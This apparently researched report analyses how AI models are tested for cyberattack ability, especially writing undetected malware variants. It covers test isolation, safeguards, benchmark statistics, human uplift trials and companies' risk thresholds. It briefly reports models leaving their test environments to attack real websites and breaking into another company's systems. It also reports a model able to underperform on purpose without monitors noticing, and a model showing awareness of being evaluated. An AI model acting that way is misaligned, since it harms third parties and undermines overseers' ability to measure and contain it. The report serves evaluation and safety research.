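The review followed two incidents that summer in which models acted outside their test environments. In one of Irregular's scenarios, the name of a fictional company happened to match a real website. The models were supposed to attack only a simulated network, but a configuration mistake gave them internet access, and in a handful of runs they targeted the real site. Irregular says such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and were hard to spot in logs full of authorised attacks. The UK government's AI Security Institute had deliberately given models internet access, because real attackers have it. It had told them which networks they could attack but not how they could use the internet. The institute later identified 19 events in which models went beyond the test, two of them involving OpenAI's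 GPT-5.6 Sol. Its staff discovered the activity three days after the test began and contained it within about an hour. In both cases, instructions about what to attack did not keep the models inside the test, so the network itself has to block them from leaving it.

Tests of malware variants also need to be isolated because they produce working malicious programs, which can do harm without the model if they get out of the laboratory.

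However, isolation makes a test less realistic. Irregular argues that some scenarios need controlled internet access because attackers rely on the internet. Security products rely on it too, as Microsoft's did in the Spora case. A product that can't reach its maker's servers may miss files it would catch on a customer's computer, so an isolated test can make variants look more dangerous than they are.

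### With safeguards and without

A safeguards-off test, in which the developer has reduced the model's refusals or filters, measures what the model can do, while a test of the public configuration measures what an ordinary user can get from it. Testers need to run and report the two separately, because a low score could otherwise mean either that the model lacks the skill or that its safeguards blocked the output.

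The difference can be large. GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on one of OpenAI's biology tests, a set of 60 questions about laboratory work. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose by 16 questions to 90%. OpenAI reports both figures because the model's actual ability is presumably somewhere in between.

Biology also provides an example of testing one model in several configurations. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers versions of the model with the full public safeguards, with the external classifiers switched off, and with neither the classifiers nor the model's own safeguards. On a task that involved evading biosecurity screening, every version with full safeguards refused, but an early version without the classifiers rarely did. The model's own training therefore provided little protection, which testing only the public configuration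 would not have revealed. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request on the task even without the classifiers.

Irregular tested GPT-5.6 Sol without the cybersecurity safeguards used for the public. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* warns that the results don't directly show how the model could be misused with those safeguards in place.

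Even a score measured with safeguards off may understate a model's ability. OpenAI calls its results a lower bound because better prompts, further training or longer runs might bring out more ability. A model could also underperform deliberately. When OpenAI's testers pushed GPT-6 Astra to do this, it could do so without the company's monitors noticing. This is not evidence that it underperformed on the cybersecurity tests, where nobody had asked it to. But deliberate underperformance may become harder to rule out. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that the newer model shows more signs of knowing when it is being evaluated.

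### Grading function and detection separately

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a model writes 100 variants, of which 60 work and 50 escape detection. The number that do both could be anywhere from 10 to 50. It is 50 if every undetected variant works, and 10 if all 40 broken variants escape detection. If a tester publishes only the two totals, readers can't tell how many variants both work and escape detection, which is the number that matters to an attacker.

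So testers need both results for every file. They also need to test whether each file works on a machine without the security product, because the product may block a file before it does anything, leaving the tester unable to tell whether it works.

Automatic graders also make mistakes. In one test where models look for software flaws, OpenAI found that the public grader could not reliably determine whether a model had found the intended flaw, which limited the scores models could get. OpenAI added a second AI agent to audit each attempt and reported the problem to the test's maintainer. ExploitGym, a test in which models turn known flaws into working attacks, has required from the start that the attack succeed and that a separate judge confirm it used the intended flaw instead of a shortcut.

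Memorized training data is another source of error. In a test called ExploitBench, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra a description of one flaw, and the model failed to build a working attack on it. It then recalled a different published flaw and succeeded with that. The model scored 100% on the full test, but OpenAI thinks the result may be inflated because the model had seen old flaws in training. A test that asks a model to rewrite well-known malware would have a similar problem, because the model might reproduce a published version that antivirus companies are likely to have a signature for.

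The defences in the test have to match those that victims use. GPT-6 Astra took 29 hours to break into a browser in one of OpenAI's supervised tests, but experts then found that the test copy lacked some of the public release's protections. Adapting the attack to the public release took another 12 hours. If the evaluation had stopped at the first success, OpenAI would have underestimated the time required by about 30%.

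### What testers publish

Irregular and OpenAI report newly discovered flaws to the software's makers and leave technical details out of what they publish. With malware variants, the sensitive material would be the samples and any description of the changes that defeated a security product. Testers can share those privately with security companies.

Irregular publishes a percentage for evasion but not the number of evasion tasks, the number of attempts at each, the security tools involved or a margin of error. There is a good reason to keep the names of the tools private, but basic statistics are much less sensitive. An attacker would probably gain little from knowing the number of attempts, and OpenAI publishes 95% confidence intervals for its own tests of jailbreak resistance.

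### Irregular's evasion scores

The evasion scores come from Atomic Challenges, a suite of short tasks with a single objective each. The tasks fall into three domains. Network attack simulation includes mapping networks and dealing with firewalls. Vulnerability research and exploitation covers finding and using software flaws. Evasion means avoiding detection by existing security and monitoring tools.

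Irregular tested GPT-5.6 Sol twice, once when it was new and again as the comparison for GPT-6 Astra. The figures in the last two columns come from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

| | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol, first report | GPT-5.6 Sol, later report | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network attack simulation | 100% | 98% | 94% | 100% |
| Vulnerability research and exploitation | 92% | 91% | 85% | 100% |
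| Evasion | 54% | 56% | 51% | 52% |
| Tasks solved at least once | 22 of 22 | 22 of 22 | Not given | 20 of 22 |

The percentages are averages over repeated attempts, so GPT-5.5 could score 54% on evasion even though Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* said that it had "solved all atomic challenges". According to the first report on Sol, GPT-5.5 had solved each of the 22 tasks at least once, which is much easier than solving them every time. A model that succeeds in 54% of attempts at a task has a 98% chance of at least one success in five tries, and one that succeeds in 10% of attempts has an 88% chance of at least one success in 20.

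Which figure is more useful depends on how failure affects the attacker. An attacker who can test in private, as in the scenario Hortea and colleagues studied, may need only one success and can discard the failures. The average is a better guide when failures happen on the victim's network, because the attacker may have to stop once the first failure reveals the attack.

Sol's scores fell in all three domains between the two reports, by five points for evasion, and Irregular doesn't explain why. The atomic suite had 22 tasks both times, but the company may have replaced some of them. It changed its other two suites, one from 197 challenges to 226 and the other from 11 to 10. Chance or a different test setup could also explain the fall. Whatever the cause, it is safer to compare GPT-6 Astra with Sol's later score.

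GPT-6 Astra is the strongest of the three models, but it is the only one reported to have left tasks unsolved. Both unsolved tasks must have been in evasion, because the model succeeded at every attempt in the other two domains. It might have been unlucky on tasks that any of these models would rarely solve, or Irregular might have introduced harder ones. The model might also have refused some attempts. OpenAI noticed that GPT-6 Astra refused more often than earlier models in some of its biology tests, and if that happened here, 52% understates what the model could do. Irregular doesn't report how many attempts ended in refusals.

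The average also doesn't show how success varied between tasks. If there were seven equally weighted evasion tasks and GPT-6 Astra never solved two of them, it must have succeeded in about 73% of its attempts at the other five. An attacker whose problem resembled one of those five would find the model considerably more reliable than the average suggests.

### Why one point is no evidence of change

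GPT-6 Astra scored one point higher than Sol on evasion, and Irregular describes the result as "essentially unchanged". Some arithmetic shows why a difference this small means nothing. Assume that each model made 100 independent attempts. For a success rate p measured over n attempts, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

With p = 0.52 and n = 100, the margin is 0.098, or about 10 percentage points, so a score of 52% is compatible with a true success rate from 42% to 62%.

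Sol's score has a margin of the same size, and the two uncertainties combine to give the difference between the scores a larger margin of about 14 points. GPT-6 Astra could be anywhere from 13 points worse than Sol at these tasks to 15 points better. Irregular would need about 19,000 attempts per model to measure the difference to within one point.

Real attempts are rarely independent, because models usually attempt each task several times. In an extreme case, a model attempts ten tasks ten times each, succeeding every time on about half the tasks and failing every time on the rest. The nine repeat attempts at each task add no information about how it would do on new tasks, so there are effectively ten observations instead of 100. The margin of error for its success rate on evasion tasks in general grows to about 31 percentage points. Comparisons between two models on the same tasks are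 less uncertain, since a task that is hard for one is often hard for the other.

Other changes were much larger. On CyScenarioBench, Irregular's suite of multi-step attacks, the average success rate rose from 27% for Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. If each model had made 100 independent attempts, the margin of error for the difference would be about 13 points, so a 32-point increase would be very unlikely to arise by chance. On FrontierCyber, where models attack real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34.

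A test with 100 attempts would probably have shown an improvement in evasion as large as the one in multi-step attacks, but it could easily have missed a gain of five or ten points. The flat scores are reasonable evidence against a large jump in evasion between these models, provided that Irregular made a fair number of attempts and that refusals didn't hide an improvement.

Irregular estimated that each success with GPT-6 Astra cost about a third as much as with Sol, assuming the same price per unit of text. The estimate covers all three suites together, so it may not hold for evasion. If it does, an attacker could get about three times as many successes for the same money, even if Astra is no better at avoiding detection, which would be throughput uplift.

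### Evasion is only a proxy for making variants

Irregular's definition of evasion covers far more than changing a program's appearance. An intruder can sometimes avoid attention by doing less on a network, without changing any programs. A model could be good at that and poor at rewriting malware. Another model might write hundreds of working variants that a monitoring tool detects immediately because they all behave the same way.

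A score of 52% therefore doesn't mean that 52% of a model's malware variants would escape detection. It also isn't comparable with the 72.7% in *LLMalMorph*, because Irregular's tasks are pass or fail, while *LLMalMorph* counted any drop in detection.

The score is consistent with Irregular's report that Sol had clear limitations in operational security, the general skill of not getting caught. Irregular expressed similar doubts about GPT-5.5. In 2025, it included evasion in its tests of GPT-5, an earlier OpenAI model. It found that GPT-5 sometimes identified the right course of action but didn't take it, because it had low confidence in the plan or turned to simpler ideas. That finding concerned hacking tasks in general, so it can't explain the later models' evasion scores, but it suggests that a failed attempt isn't always due to missing knowledge.

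Outsiders could learn about variants from the evasion tests only if they had a separate score for any tasks in which the model has to change a program so that a security product no longer recognises it. Even then, the score would be little evidence that the model can keep producing variants unless it had to succeed repeatedly with the same program, each time in a form that the previous detections didn't cover.

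### What the other tests measure

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra lists six automated cybersecurity tests.

| Test | What the model has to do | Size |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Turn known flaws in the part of a browser that runs web pages' code into attacks | 41 flaws |
| ExploitBench, internal version | Do the same with flaws published after the model's training data ends | Not given |
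| SEC-bench Pro | Find flaws in the same kind of browser software | 183 flaws |
| ExploitGym | Turn known flaws into attacks that run code on a target | 869 flaws |
| SRE-Bench | Work out how finished programs function without their source code | 262 files |
| Sandbox Bench | Break software of the kind that OpenAI uses in its own systems | 22 challenges |

None of these tests isolates the generation of polymorphic malware, and as OpenAI describes them, none measures whether a security product would detect the attack. SRE-Bench comes closest, because some of its programs involve malware removal. GPT-6 Astra solved 99.2% of its challenges within four tries, compared with 68.7% for Sol. But the test measures how well a model understands a program, an ability that analysts also use to take malware apart.

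Anthropic names similar tests in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The card's summary mentions ExploitBench, ExploitGym, and tests on Firefox and open-source software, all of which involve finding or exploiting flaws.

OpenAI's definition of Critical, its highest risk level for cybersecurity, has the same emphasis. A model reaches this level if it can develop working attacks on unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. Meeting the second condition might require a model to avoid detection, but neither condition mentions it. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical even though its evasion score was no better than its predecessor's.

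These priorities are understandable because a previously unknown flaw in a popular browser could expose millions of people at once, whereas a new variant of a password stealer only adds to a huge supply of existing ones. As a result, a company can know in detail how well its model attacks browsers but have no figure for how well it rewrites malware.

The newest official test follows the same pattern. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network designed with security in mind and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be as low as about 74%, which would still be alarming. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50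 in computing.

The institute had switched off the model's cybersecurity safeguards, and a setup error gave the model a head start. No security team was watching the network, so the result shows a great deal about the model's ability to break in but almost nothing about whether it could avoid detection. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wants organisations to reassess their resilience now. That seems sensible, since many small organisations have nobody watching their networks either.

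Tests of this kind are replacing shorter ones partly because models now score so high on the shorter ones that those tests can no longer measure improvement. OpenAI retired two cybersecurity tests before the release of GPT-6 Astra because recent models were getting nearly everything right, and GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench even at its lowest reasoning setting. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) described the same problem across the industry in July. Of the three domains in Irregular's atomic suite, only evasion still has room for a higher score.

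Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* gives another reason for the change. Real operations chain many tasks together, so a test of one task can't show whether a model can complete the whole chain. When Irregular introduced its first suite of full scenarios, no model had solved any of them. GPT-6 Astra solved nine of ten scenarios at least once on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's current benchmark of this type.

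Even with longer scenarios, testers would still need a narrow test for malware variants. A variant may have contributed little to a simulated attack's success. The target's defences might have missed the original program too, or the attacker might have got in without malware. Testers could check by running the same scenario once with the original program and once with a variant, but they would first need to know that the variant worked.

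The direct measurements of variants still come from academic studies, such as those by Hortea and colleagues and Coppolino and colleagues, and from *LLMalMorph*. Those studies examined earlier or much smaller models than Irregular and the AI Security Institute now test. A red team could get more current results by giving a new model Hortea and colleagues' task and adding a mutation engine for comparison and security products that watch the programs run, both of which the original study lacked.

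## Does access to a model make people better attackers?

In a RAND trial, access to 2025 chatbots made little measurable difference to how often people completed a simulated cyberattack. A few months later, RAND gave the same challenges to an AI agent, which solved all of them with very little human help. Neither study measured the ability to create malware variants, so both provide only indirect evidence about polymorphic malware.

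### RAND's trial of 157 people

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) commissioned RAND to find out how much AI helps attackers below expert level. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the randomised trial, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Some of the 157 participants were novices and others had technical backgrounds. Half could use leading models of the time, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half worked without AI. The researchers compared how many people in each group completed three attack chains, which are practice attacks with several steps.

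Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI than without it among novices, and 5 points higher among technical participants. These differences were generally not statistically significant, so they could plausibly be due to chance.

Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster. These differences weren't significant either. They also compare only the people who finished, which can mislead even in a randomised trial. Suppose two people out of ten finish without AI, in two hours each. With AI, the same two finish in one hour each, and three slower people who would otherwise have failed finish in four hours each. The average finishing time rises from 2 hours to 2.8, although AI slowed nobody down. If AI helped weaker participants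 finish in RAND's trial, the ratios may understate how much time it saved.

The models' safeguards also hindered some participants. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse to answer, and 40% of those (about one in five AI users) needed three or more follow-ups. The same people might have done better with models that never refused.

### What an insignificant result rules out

RAND's trial was too small to rule out a large effect on the easiest chain. If half the participants were novices, about 39 with AI and 39 without, and roughly half of those novices completed the easiest chain, the margin of error for the difference between the groups would be about 22 percentage points. An estimated gain of 18 points would then be compatible with anything from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 40.

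The results for the harder chains are more informative. If 2025 models had enabled most people to complete them, even a small trial would have shown it. But when nearly everyone fails, the completion rate doesn't show who gave up at the start and who almost finished. AI did help novices make some progress, and it helped most with the first questions in each chain, an effect Aguirre and colleagues call "onboarding" uplift. They think AI gave people some basic skills, or the motivation to continue, more than it improved their performance throughout.

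*Script Kiddie Uplift*, by Che, Poveda and colleagues, directly measured how much code written by mid-2025 models helps script kiddies, who are attackers with little skill who rely on tools made by others. In 101 attempts at eight tasks, 38 novices got an average of 0.88 steps further with the code than with only the internet. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.16 to 1.71 steps, so the gain is unlikely to be pure chance, but it could be very small. A second analysis, which compared the results task by task, also found a gain, but it was not statistically significant. Che and colleagues attribute this to having only eight tasks.

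The two studies are reasonably consistent. Novices with AI got further, but few of them in RAND's trial completed anything difficult. Getting one step further helps a criminal little if the attack still fails, but it may encourage them to keep trying, which is why RAND advises companies to prepare for more persistent attackers.

Two biology studies suggest that findings about how much models help people can go out of date as models improve. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), 153 people with minimal laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete a set of laboratory tasks. The core tasks were completed by 5.2% of those with access to models and 6.6% of those with only the internet, or about four people against five. The true effect could have been anything from a fall of roughly 9 percentage points to a rise of 6. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026)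 reviewed the participants' transcripts in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 gave better advice.

The choice of task also matters. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with models did far better than novices without them at biology tasks done entirely on a computer. Writing malware is also done entirely on a computer, so a lack of laboratory skill doesn't hold novices back.

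### An agent solved the same challenges

*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre et al., 2026) repeated RAND's challenges with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6. Claude Code runs commands itself, reads the results and tries again, whereas a chatbot's user has to carry out its advice and report back when something goes wrong.

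It solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Most people in the original trial failed the harder challenges despite having eight hours. The researchers' prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and they intervened only when programs stopped responding. They conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now carry out attacks that both novices and fairly technical people had failed to carry out with chatbots.

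That is probably right for these challenges, but no novices took part in the re-test. RAND researchers ran the agent, and they may have noticed a stalled program sooner than a beginner would. One model also built on progress another model had already made on the same target, which saved time and money. An agent starting from scratch might have needed longer.

The re-test used newer models and ran them as agents instead of chatbots, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from each change. The participants might have done nearly as well with Opus 4.6 in an ordinary chat window, or they might still have got stuck while following its instructions.

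When a person carries out an attack, the result depends on whether they can understand and apply the model's advice. If an agent does nearly all the work, its own ability mostly determines the result. In both cases, the quality of the model's advice is no longer the main thing to measure. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time whoever runs it. A novice who would have succeeded 5% of the time alone gains 85 percentage points, and an expert who would have succeeded 70% of the time gains 20. The novice hasn't learned anything and would be back at 5% without the agent. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) makes a similar distinction between what people know how to do and what AI enables them to do.

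### Do novices really gain the most?

Some evidence supports skill-levelling, the idea that AI helps weaker people most. RAND's estimates were higher for novices, and EURECOM's *Decompiling the Synergy* (2025) found a similar pattern when people used AI to reverse-engineer programs. In the script-kiddie study, weaker performers closed an average of 47% of the gap to the best ones. Some of that improvement may not be due to AI, because people who do unusually badly in one round tend to do better in the next even without help.

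A much larger comparison, reported in IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026), found the opposite. The training company Hack The Box compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that didn't in a three-day hacking competition it ran. Experienced teams did better with agents, while less skilled teams did worse. Teams chose whether to use agents, so the weaker teams that used them may have differed from those that didn't. A plausible explanation for the result is that an agent needs an expert to notice when it gets stuck or follows a false lead, but not when it can finish a task alone. RAND's challenges were easy enough that Claude Code rarely needed such help.

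Real attacks provide some evidence that novices can now carry out substantial attacks with a model's help. *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that one inexperienced attacker breached 14 companies with two coding agents, though he left serious flaws in his own work. We can't know how he would have done with ordinary hacking tools, or how many other beginners tried the same thing and failed.

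Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) covers more people, examining 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Traditionally, only the most skilled attackers could work across every stage of an attack, but Anthropic found that this was no longer so. Using a coding agent rather than another form of access made no difference to how dangerous someone's activity was. This seems to conflict with RAND's re-test, but most of the period came before the models that RAND used. The analysis also includes only accounts that Anthropic caught, and it has no comparison group of attackers without AI.

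### What follows for malware variants

Hortea and colleagues also used Claude Opus 4.6, which makes their work easier to connect with RAND's. In their experiment, the model repeatedly wrote a working data-stealing program and corrected its own mistakes. In RAND's re-test, it attacked practice systems with hardly any guidance. A novice with an agent could therefore plausibly produce many working versions of a malicious program, if the model's safeguards allowed it. But Hortea and colleagues built the system that generated and tested the programs, and nobody has published a test of whether a novice could get an agent to build one.

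RAND's studies provide no evidence on whether the malware versions would escape detection. The practice systems had known weaknesses and no active defenders, so an attacker could succeed without avoiding detection. Hortea and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that the versions would escape, since one signature matched all of them.

The Zero Energy network that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into was better protected than RAND's practice systems. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the older GPT-6 Astra also broke in on every completed run. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the network had automated endpoint protection, which is software that looks for malicious activity on individual computers, but that no people or AI systems responded to the attack. A company that investigates its endpoint alerts might have stopped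 the models. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, and Irregular's evasion tests have no human participants either.

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published trial in which people try to make malware variants or avoid detection with a model's help. The closest recent study is *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), in which participants used an AI assistant during a live 24-hour hacking competition while autonomous agents tried the same challenges. This is a good way to find out what people add to a model, but it can't show how much the assistant helped the participants, because all of them had it.

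### The missing trial

A trial of malware variants would need to separate the effects that RAND's two studies combined. It could use three randomly assigned groups of people and a set of runs without people.

| Group | Available help |
|---|---|
| Existing tools | The internet and the kinds of tool that criminals already use |
| Chatbot | The same, plus a current model that can only give advice and write code |
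| Agent | The same, plus the same model running as an agent |
| Agent alone | No participant, only a fixed instruction |

Comparing the chatbot group with the existing-tools group would show how much the model's advice helps, and comparing the agent group with the chatbot group would show how much more it helps to have the model do the work. If the agent did as well alone as with a novice, the novice would have added nothing.

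The existing-tools group is the easiest to get wrong. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that the fair comparison is with conventional tools, so this group would need mutation engines and crypting services as well as the internet. Researchers would also have to keep the group from using AI, as the biology trial did by blocking language models on participants' laptops and on the network.

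The main outcome could be the share of participants who produce at least one variant that works, does the original program's job and remains undetected for a week. Counting people is better than counting files, since one participant's files might all fail for the same reason. The researchers would also record time, cost and partial progress, in case nearly everyone failed. They should choose the main outcome before the trial starts, because with enough measures to pick from, one will probably look significant by chance.

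The defenders are the hardest part to design. Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that the usual hacking challenges represent defensive monitoring poorly. Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include active defenders who can detect and counter an attack. They admit that such tests cost far more and that the results depend on how good the defenders are. For malware variants, the isolated test network would need current security products and analysts who can write new rules during the week. The analysts should have AI tools, since real defenders do, and they shouldn't know which group a file came from.

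If a study uses active defenders, a rule that an analyst writes after seeing one participant's file may also catch the next participant's file, and that participant would then fail because of someone else's mistake. The researchers could avoid this by resetting the defences for each participant, but the analysts would have to repeat a lot of work.

The trial would also have to be larger than RAND's. If 40% of novices succeeded with existing tools and 58% with a model, researchers would need about 120 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Three groups of novices would total about 360 people, more than twice as many as RAND recruited for its whole trial. Detecting a 5-point gain would require about 1,500 people in each group.

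A trial of that size would take months, and the models could be out of date before it ended. RAND's participants finished in January 2026, and by April publicly available agents could solve challenges that the participants couldn't. The results from the existing-tools group would stay useful for longer, because they don't depend on any model. Researchers could run each new agent against the same defended network and compare its results with that group's, at least until criminals' tools or the defences had changed too much for the comparison to be fair.

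## How do test results shape safeguards and release decisions?

AI companies release new models every few months, so they can't wait for a trial like that. They use the tests they have to decide what to block and when to release a model.

Malware is subject to usage rules, which cover individual requests, and capability thresholds, which cover a whole model. Asking for a password stealer breaks the usage rules even if the model would have written a poor one. If tests suggest that a model can do something dangerous enough to cross a threshold, the company has to strengthen its protections before release, or even during development. Malware variants fall almost entirely under the usage rules, because the thresholds focus on unknown software flaws and on attacks that a model carries out from start to finish.

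### Refusals, classifiers and account action

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI enforces its usage rules in layers. Training makes the model refuse some requests. For higher-risk uses, classifiers also monitor the model's internal activity while it writes. If they find signs of harmful content, the system pauses the answer until a separate check decides whether to block it. Every conversation also goes through two more monitors: a fast one that flags anything related to cybersecurity or biology, and a slower one that can reason about OpenAI's policy and decides whether to block the response.

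OpenAI also acts against accounts. It looks for patterns across conversations, because steps that are each acceptable can add up to something harmful. Depending on what it finds, it may monitor the user more closely, ask them to apply for verified access, or ban them. It can also make the model refuse more requests from a suspicious account, including most of the dual-use security work that Astra normally helps with. Two people who type the same request can therefore get different answers, so a single block rate does not apply to both.

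### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out what the company must do when a model reaches a defined level of danger. The definitions for cybersecurity appear in the February 2026 report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

| Level | What the model can do | When OpenAI must have safeguards |
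|---|---|---|
| High | Remove existing bottlenecks to scaling cyberattacks, including by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Before release |
| Critical | Find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal | During development as well, even if OpenAI doesn't plan a release |

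At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decision. This process doesn't require anyone outside the company to agree that a model is safe enough.

In July 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High but not Critical. According to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), Sol could find flaws and write pieces of attacks but couldn't complete an attack on a well-protected target by itself.

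On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its next model, Astra. Because of this, it paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training.

By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra did much better than Sol on OpenAI's internal version of ExploitBench, a set of 20 serious recent flaws, and found and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. In expert-supervised tests, it built an attack that ran commands on a computer once the browser opened a malicious web page, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of a well-protected operating system.

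This evidence mainly concerns unknown flaws, one of the two ways to reach Critical. It is strong, but the definition requires success against "many" well-protected systems, and OpenAI doesn't say how many. Irregular's results were more mixed. Astra found unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and the model solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's experts gave Astra web access and up to 64 helper agents, while Irregular tested it without public internet access, which may explain some of the difference. A stricter reading of the definition might have left Astra at High, so OpenAI's rating looks cautious.

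OpenAI released Astra on 3 September despite its Critical rating because it believed that the new safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. The release came less than four weeks after OpenAI first raised the possibility of a Critical rating.

The thresholds may change. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising the framework. In that breach, AI agents taking the ExploitGym test broke into another company's systems. The September assessment of Astra still used the definition of Critical given above.

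### Could malware variants cross a threshold?

The ability to produce malware variants could not by itself make a model Critical under the present wording. A new version of a password stealer doesn't exploit an unknown flaw, and producing it is only one step of an attack. The skill might help a model attack a well-protected target, whose defenders would probably recognise known malware, but the model would still have to carry out the rest of the attack.

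The definition of High is broader. It covers any model that removes existing bottlenecks to scaling attacks, and the word "including" suggests that the two kinds of automation it lists are only examples. If detection limits how many computers a criminal can infect, a model that reliably produced undetected variants would arguably remove a bottleneck. It would have to do much better than Claude Opus 4.6 did in tests by Hortea and colleagues, where one signature matched all 100 programs in each set. It would also have to offer more than the crypting services that criminals can already buy.

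OpenAI's planning focuses on larger disasters. Its three scenarios for catastrophic misuse are an attack that spreads by itself through a widely used system, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and a break-in at international financial systems with multibillion-dollar consequences. For each, the company asks whether the model makes any part of the attack easier or cheaper, including staying inside a network after breaking in. A supply of malware variants could help with such an attack, but only as one part of a much larger operation.

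Other companies set different thresholds. In January 2026, Anthropic's was the ability to significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive cyberattacks. Its examples included developing complex malware and running extensive break-ins that are hard to detect. A model reached Google DeepMind's threshold, which named no techniques, if it gave enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm at a severe scale.

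Malware therefore fits more easily under Anthropic's wording, but variants might not. A thousand versions of a simple password stealer are neither complex nor, in the usual sense, destructive. Google DeepMind's wording could cover them if they did enough damage in total, but no published study provides a good basis for estimating that damage.

The Frontier Model Forum lists five abilities that may indicate that a model has crossed a threshold: developing complex malware, planning attacks, finding unknown flaws, gaining wider access within a system, and attacking well-protected targets without human help. The Forum recommends testing whether a model does these things significantly better than other available resources, and considering the results together.

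It also acknowledges that companies have no agreed definition of "significant" uplift. They also haven't settled whether to count small gains spread across many novices, or only the help that one attacker gets with a large attack. This makes variants a hard case, because any added harm will probably come from many criminals each doing slightly better, and a threshold written for a single catastrophic attack could miss it.

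### From a test result to a claim about risk

A company that says its model is safe enough has to show how its test results support that claim. It can do so with a safety case, a structured argument that sets out every step. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how one could work for cyberattacks. The template supports an argument from inability, which holds that the model poses no unacceptable risk, even without safeguards, because it lacks the necessary skills.

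The developer starts with a threat, made up of an attacker, a type of harm and a target. Since nobody can safely test a real attack, the developer picks a proxy task that calls on the same skills, tests the model on it, and argues from the result back to the threat. An invented safety case for malware variants might look like this:

1. **Threat:** A criminal who can't program uses the model to keep a password stealer undetected on home computers for a week.
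2. **Proxy task:** The model has to rewrite a known password stealer so that it still works and current security products miss it.
3. **Test result:** The model succeeds in 2 of 100 attempts.
4. **Claim:** The model doesn't help this criminal enough to create an unacceptable risk.

The argument also depends on the claim that the proxy task represents the threat well. Goemans and colleagues want developers to state this claim openly and support it, for example with expert opinion or baseline experiments. They also want developers to list reasons the argument could fail, which they call defeaters.

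A criminal can try more than once. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, 100 attempts have an 87% chance of producing at least one working, undetected variant. An accurate test result of 2% therefore doesn't show that the model is of little use to a criminal, unless the criminal has no way to tell which attempt succeeded.

A proxy can also measure the wrong thing. If the developer had tested how different the model's versions look and found only near-copies, that wouldn't show that the model lacks the capability, because even a near-copy escapes an exact-match signature. A low score on Irregular's evasion tests wouldn't show this either, because the model might have failed only at tasks that don't involve rewriting malware.

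When a developer argues that a model is safe because it lacks a capability, the dangerous proxy test is one that the model fails even though it could do the real task. If the proxy is easier than the real task, the model may pass without being a threat, and the developer ends up with safeguards it didn't need.

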